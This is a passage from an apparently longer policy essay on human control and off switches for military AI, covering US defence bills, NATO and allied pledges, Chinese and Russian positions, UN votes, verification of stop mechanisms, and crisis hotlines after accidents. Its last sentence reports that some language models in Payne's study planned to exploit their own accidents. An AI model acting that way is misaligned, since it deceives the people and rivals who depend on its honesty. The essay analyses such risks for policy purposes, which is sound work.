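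In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress had already declared a policy that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The Senate committee's draft would turn this general policy into a prohibition. The prohibition would not cover software that helps to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill, or software used to warn a president that an attack is under way.

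To address that gap, the House version would make the Pentagon set guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, including planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Guidelines are weaker than a ban, but they suit decision-support systems better. A ban on AI that influences decisions would rule out every useful intelligence tool. Guidelines can instead require staff to disclose that software produced an assessment and to be ready to work without that software.

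How much of this will become law is still unsettled. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards. The latest House text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Its titles on procurement and research contain requirements for the operational autonomy of uncrewed surface vessels, but no section on human judgement, shutdown or nuclear launch. Little can be inferred from this omission, because the committee's own bill, U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), also omits those subjects from the corresponding titles. The Senate's safeguards therefore count for now as neither enacted nor defeated.

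### What allies have promised

NATO included governability among the six principles in its first AI strategy, adopted in October 2021. Under this principle, allies should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation of systems" when those systems behave in unintended ways. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's, but "such as" allows other remedies, and NATO also requires appropriate human-machine interaction. Neither text mentions escalation.

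NATO cannot punish an ally that ignores the governability principle, and most of the alliance's forces belong to its members. A common rule could still matter a great deal. In 2003, an American battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. In a multinational force, the officer who first sees a system behaving in an unintended way may serve in a different army from the crew who can stop it. Allies would need to agree in advance whose orders to stop a system must be followed, which the principle does not specify.

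The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. It is not legally binding, and no body checks whether the states that endorsed it comply.

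The first version, from February 2023, also called on states to maintain human control over nuclear decisions. The United States removed that passage from the version it opened for endorsement in November. It is still committed to such control under a paper that it submitted with Britain and France to a nuclear non-proliferation conference in 2022. In it, the three states promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters most because it extends the commitment from the launch order to the warnings and assessments that precede it.

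American enthusiasm for such texts has since faded. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign a declaration of principles, and fewer than half of the governments present signed.

### Where Russia and China stand

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. This one-sentence statement is the only joint promise by the American and Chinese leaders on this subject. It has some value because a Chinese officer who opposes automated launch can now cite Xi. But it covers only the decision itself, not the warnings and advice that inform it.

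China's own statements go further on the ability to stop conventional weapons. In a December 2021 position paper, China argued that humans should always control the relevant weapon systems and be able to halt them at any time. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2022, it defined unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal and fully autonomous, kill indiscriminately, evolve by themselves, and cannot be terminated once started.

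China therefore treats the lack of an off switch as part of what makes a weapon unacceptable, which is encouraging. But its definition is very narrow, because a weapon must have all five features to meet it. Almost any weapon that an armed force would want to buy falls outside the definition, including one with an off switch that no operator could reach in time.

Russia also accepts the principle that humans should be able to intervene. Its papers for the Geneva talks mention correcting or deactivating a weapon as one means of control. But Russia argues that existing international law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The Russian and American positions are closer than the two countries' rhetoric suggests, because the word "appropriate" in the American directive gives the Pentagon much the same freedom.

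### The votes at the United Nations

In late 2025 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It called for these systems to remain under human control and oversight. Around 115 states voted in favour, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia.

Given the promise of 2022, the American vote was probably not a rejection of human control itself. A government can support human control and still object to a resolution that covers all of nuclear command, including communications software and early warning, where its forces may want AI. It may also doubt that states without nuclear weapons should set the terms. Russia has long preferred to keep discussion of autonomous weapons in the Geneva talks, which work by consensus, so any participant can block an agreement. These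 objections have some merit, but they leave the states that own the weapons outside the broadest statement on how to control them.

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records a very large majority for a General Assembly resolution, but UN talks in November 2026 produced only an agreement to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and says the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

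### Why inspectors cannot check an off switch

A binding rule would also need some form of verification. Arms control inspectors have traditionally counted objects, for example by finding missile silos on satellite photographs or looking inside a bomber's weapon bay, but they cannot count an off switch that consists of software. If Russian inspectors watched an American drone obey a stop order, they would learn only that this drone obeyed it that day. Engineers could load different software onto the whole fleet the same evening.

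Letting inspectors read the drone's code would not solve the problem. No armed force would agree to it, because the code would show them how the drone recognises targets and how to jam it. If the drone relies on machine learning, much of its behaviour also comes from millions of numerical settings, which inspectors cannot read like written rules.

Cryptography offers partial help. Without access to the code, an inspector could record a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anybody alters the code, and compare it with one taken on a later visit. But the drone's computer has to calculate the number, and a dishonest owner could make it report the old one. Legitimate updates are also a problem because each one changes the fingerprint, and the Pentagon now wants new models in use within a month.

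States could instead check things that leave traces outside the software.

| What to check | How | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Exchange the standing orders on who may stop which systems | Issue secret orders that differ |
| Exercises | Let foreign observers choose the moment for a stop order and time the response | Use a specially prepared crew or vehicle |
| Incident reports | Compare each report with what the other side's sensors recorded | Omit incidents that nobody else noticed |
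| Physical interlocks | Examine vehicles that the inspectors pick at random | Remove the device after the visit |

Physical interlocks have a good precedent. To show that its B-1B bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons, the US Air Force welded metal sleeves into the mounts for cruise missiles and removed the electrical connectors that nuclear arms needed. Russian inspectors could see the changes, and reversing them would have taken visible work. Similarly, a drone's weapons could draw power only through a removable plug, or a separate receiver could cut the firing circuit.

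Choosing vehicles at random makes cheating risky even when inspectors examine only a few. Suppose that 10 drones in a fleet of 200 lack the interlock. Inspectors who examine 10 drones have about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and if they examine 30 the chance rises to 81 per cent. These odds do not apply to software, because the owner can change it on all 200 drones after the inspectors leave.

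Exercises would reveal the most about governability, since they test the people as well as the device. European states have already notified each other of large manoeuvres and admitted foreign officers to watch them under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Observers at an AI exercise could record how long a crew takes to notice an injected fault and stop the system. Armed forces would resist this, because a rival could also learn from the results how much time it has to exploit a fault.

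Incomplete verification matters less for an agreement to keep off switches in military AI than for a treaty that limits warheads. Secretly keeping extra warheads gives a country an advantage, but secretly removing off switches mostly endangers the country that does it, so most governments have their own reasons to comply. The exception is a government that wants others to believe it has given up control, as in the automated nuclear threats that Schwartz and Horowitz studied. That government would announce that it had removed its off switches, so inspectors would have little to discover.

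### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Rules about visible behaviour avoid the inspection problem, since each side can watch the other comply. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks between their navies. It did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail. The two navies agreed to:

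- keep well clear of each other's ships to avoid collisions, and not to manoeuvre through the other side's formations
- refrain from simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships
- use agreed signals to announce their intentions
- meet every year to review incidents, with naval officers and not politicians in charge

Serious incidents became less common, and the agreement survived some of the worst periods of the Cold War. It suited both navies, whose captains did not want to lose ships by accident, and the annual meetings let officers settle complaints quietly.

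CNAS proposed a counterpart for autonomous systems in 2021, and Horowitz has renewed the idea this year. In the imaginary strait encounter between Blue and Red, two familiar rules would have been enough to stop the escalation. A ban on cutting across another vessel's path would have prevented Blue's first move at 10 seconds, and a ban on pointing targeting radars at the other side's craft would have prevented Red's reply at 15 seconds. Engineers can build both rules into the boats before they sail, so nobody has to intervene in time. The rules also address inadvertent escalation, which an off switch does little to prevent.

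New rules would have to cover problems that crewed ships do not have. The parties could require autonomous craft to carry an identifying light or radio signal, so that a captain knows the boat ahead may not recognise an improvised warning. They could forbid jamming a craft's control link in peacetime, which would remove one cause of lost contact. They would also have to agree on what an uncrewed vessel's owner may do to protect it. When a Chinese crew seized an American underwater glider off the Philippines in December 2016, China returned it five days later, ending the dispute. If one automated fleet seized a craft from another, an armed response could follow within seconds.

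An incidents agreement can do little in cyberspace, where the other side often cannot tell who acted or whether a program was autonomous. It also depends on both sides being willing to comply. The United States and China agreed in 2014 on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, but dangerous encounters continued because each side still wanted to contest the other's presence. Such an agreement can prevent a clash that neither government wants, but it does not stop harassment that a government has ordered.

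### Limits on AI in nuclear command

A ban on AI launch decisions does not restrict the use of AI for warning and advice, so arms control specialists have looked for more practical commitments. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

As a safeguard, states might promise each other that no leader will receive a warning of attack based on AI alone. Each state would keep a second sensor whose data reach officers without passing through the same model. A rival could not verify this from outside, but the arrangement would also protect each state from false alarms, and a government could describe it in general terms without revealing where its sensors are.

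CNAS also suggested banning uncrewed nuclear launch platforms. This ban would be easier to monitor than a rule on software, because a bomber without a cockpit looks different from one with a cockpit. Russia is unlikely to accept it while developing Poseidon, which the ban would cover. The United States and China would give up less, and a promise between them would extend the Lima statement from the decision to use nuclear weapons to the weapons themselves.

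Broader limits, such as a promise to keep all AI out of nuclear command, would probably fail because states have not agreed on what NC3 includes. Such a promise would also exclude uses that make an accident less likely, such as software that detects a broken sensor. States would do better to start with a short list of functions they can agree to forbid.

### Telling a rival that it was an accident

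When a system has already done harm, its owner has to stop it and then persuade the other side that nobody ordered the attack. Governments have built channels for such explanations. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline, a link for written messages, in 1963, after slow communications had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon and a risk of war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their warning systems and signs of interference with those systems.

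The 1971 agreement is the closest existing model for what AI would require, but its obligations concern nuclear accidents and missile warning. States could write a similar duty for autonomous weapons and cyber tools. If a weapon or tool left its area, attacked without authority or stopped responding, its owner would have to tell the other side immediately and say what was being done to stop it.

A communication channel helps only if officials use it and the other side answers. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India did not use the hotline between the two armed forces and acknowledged the accident publicly two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate, partly because the missile carried no warhead and the countries were not in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister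 declined a call from his American counterpart.

Even a prompt message may fail to convince a rival, because a government that attacked on purpose also has reason to claim an accident. Suppose the rival thinks an attack is equally likely to have been accidental or deliberate. It expects the attacker to send a message claiming an accident after 90 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of deliberate attacks. The message should then raise its estimate of the probability of an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent. The table uses invented numbers to compare a message alone with one accompanied by an immediate halt to every similar system in the region.

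| What the rival observes | Chance after an accident | Chance after a deliberate attack | Belief in an accident, from 50% | Belief in an accident, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message | 90% | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| A message and a general halt | 80% | 10% | 89% | 67% |

The halt is persuasive because it weakens the side that orders it, and a government planning a further attack would be unlikely to ground its own drones at the start. Governability therefore has a diplomatic use as well as a military one. A theatre commander who can recall an entire class of drones within minutes can give the rival's leaders visible evidence that no further attack is planned before they decide how to respond. However, the commander may be unable to do this when halting the drones would expose friendly forces to attack, as is often the case in a crisis.

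AI also makes a true explanation harder to give. After the Indian accident, New Delhi first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, but months later it dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. The owner of a machine-learning system may need weeks to find out why the system acted as it did. If the owner's first account turns out to be wrong, the rival is less likely to believe the second. The owner could show the rival the system's records, but these would reveal how it chooses targets, and the rival might suspect they were forged. A third party might also fake a message by imitating an official's voice or breaking into the channel.

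States can prepare for some of this in peacetime by agreeing on codes that authenticate a message, like those they already use for launch orders. They can also agree on a short form that reports only what the sender knows about which system acted, when contact was lost and what order has gone out to stop it, and rehearse the exchange in joint exercises. They should keep language models from drafting or sending such messages without a person's approval, because some of Payne's models produced plans to exploit their own accidents.
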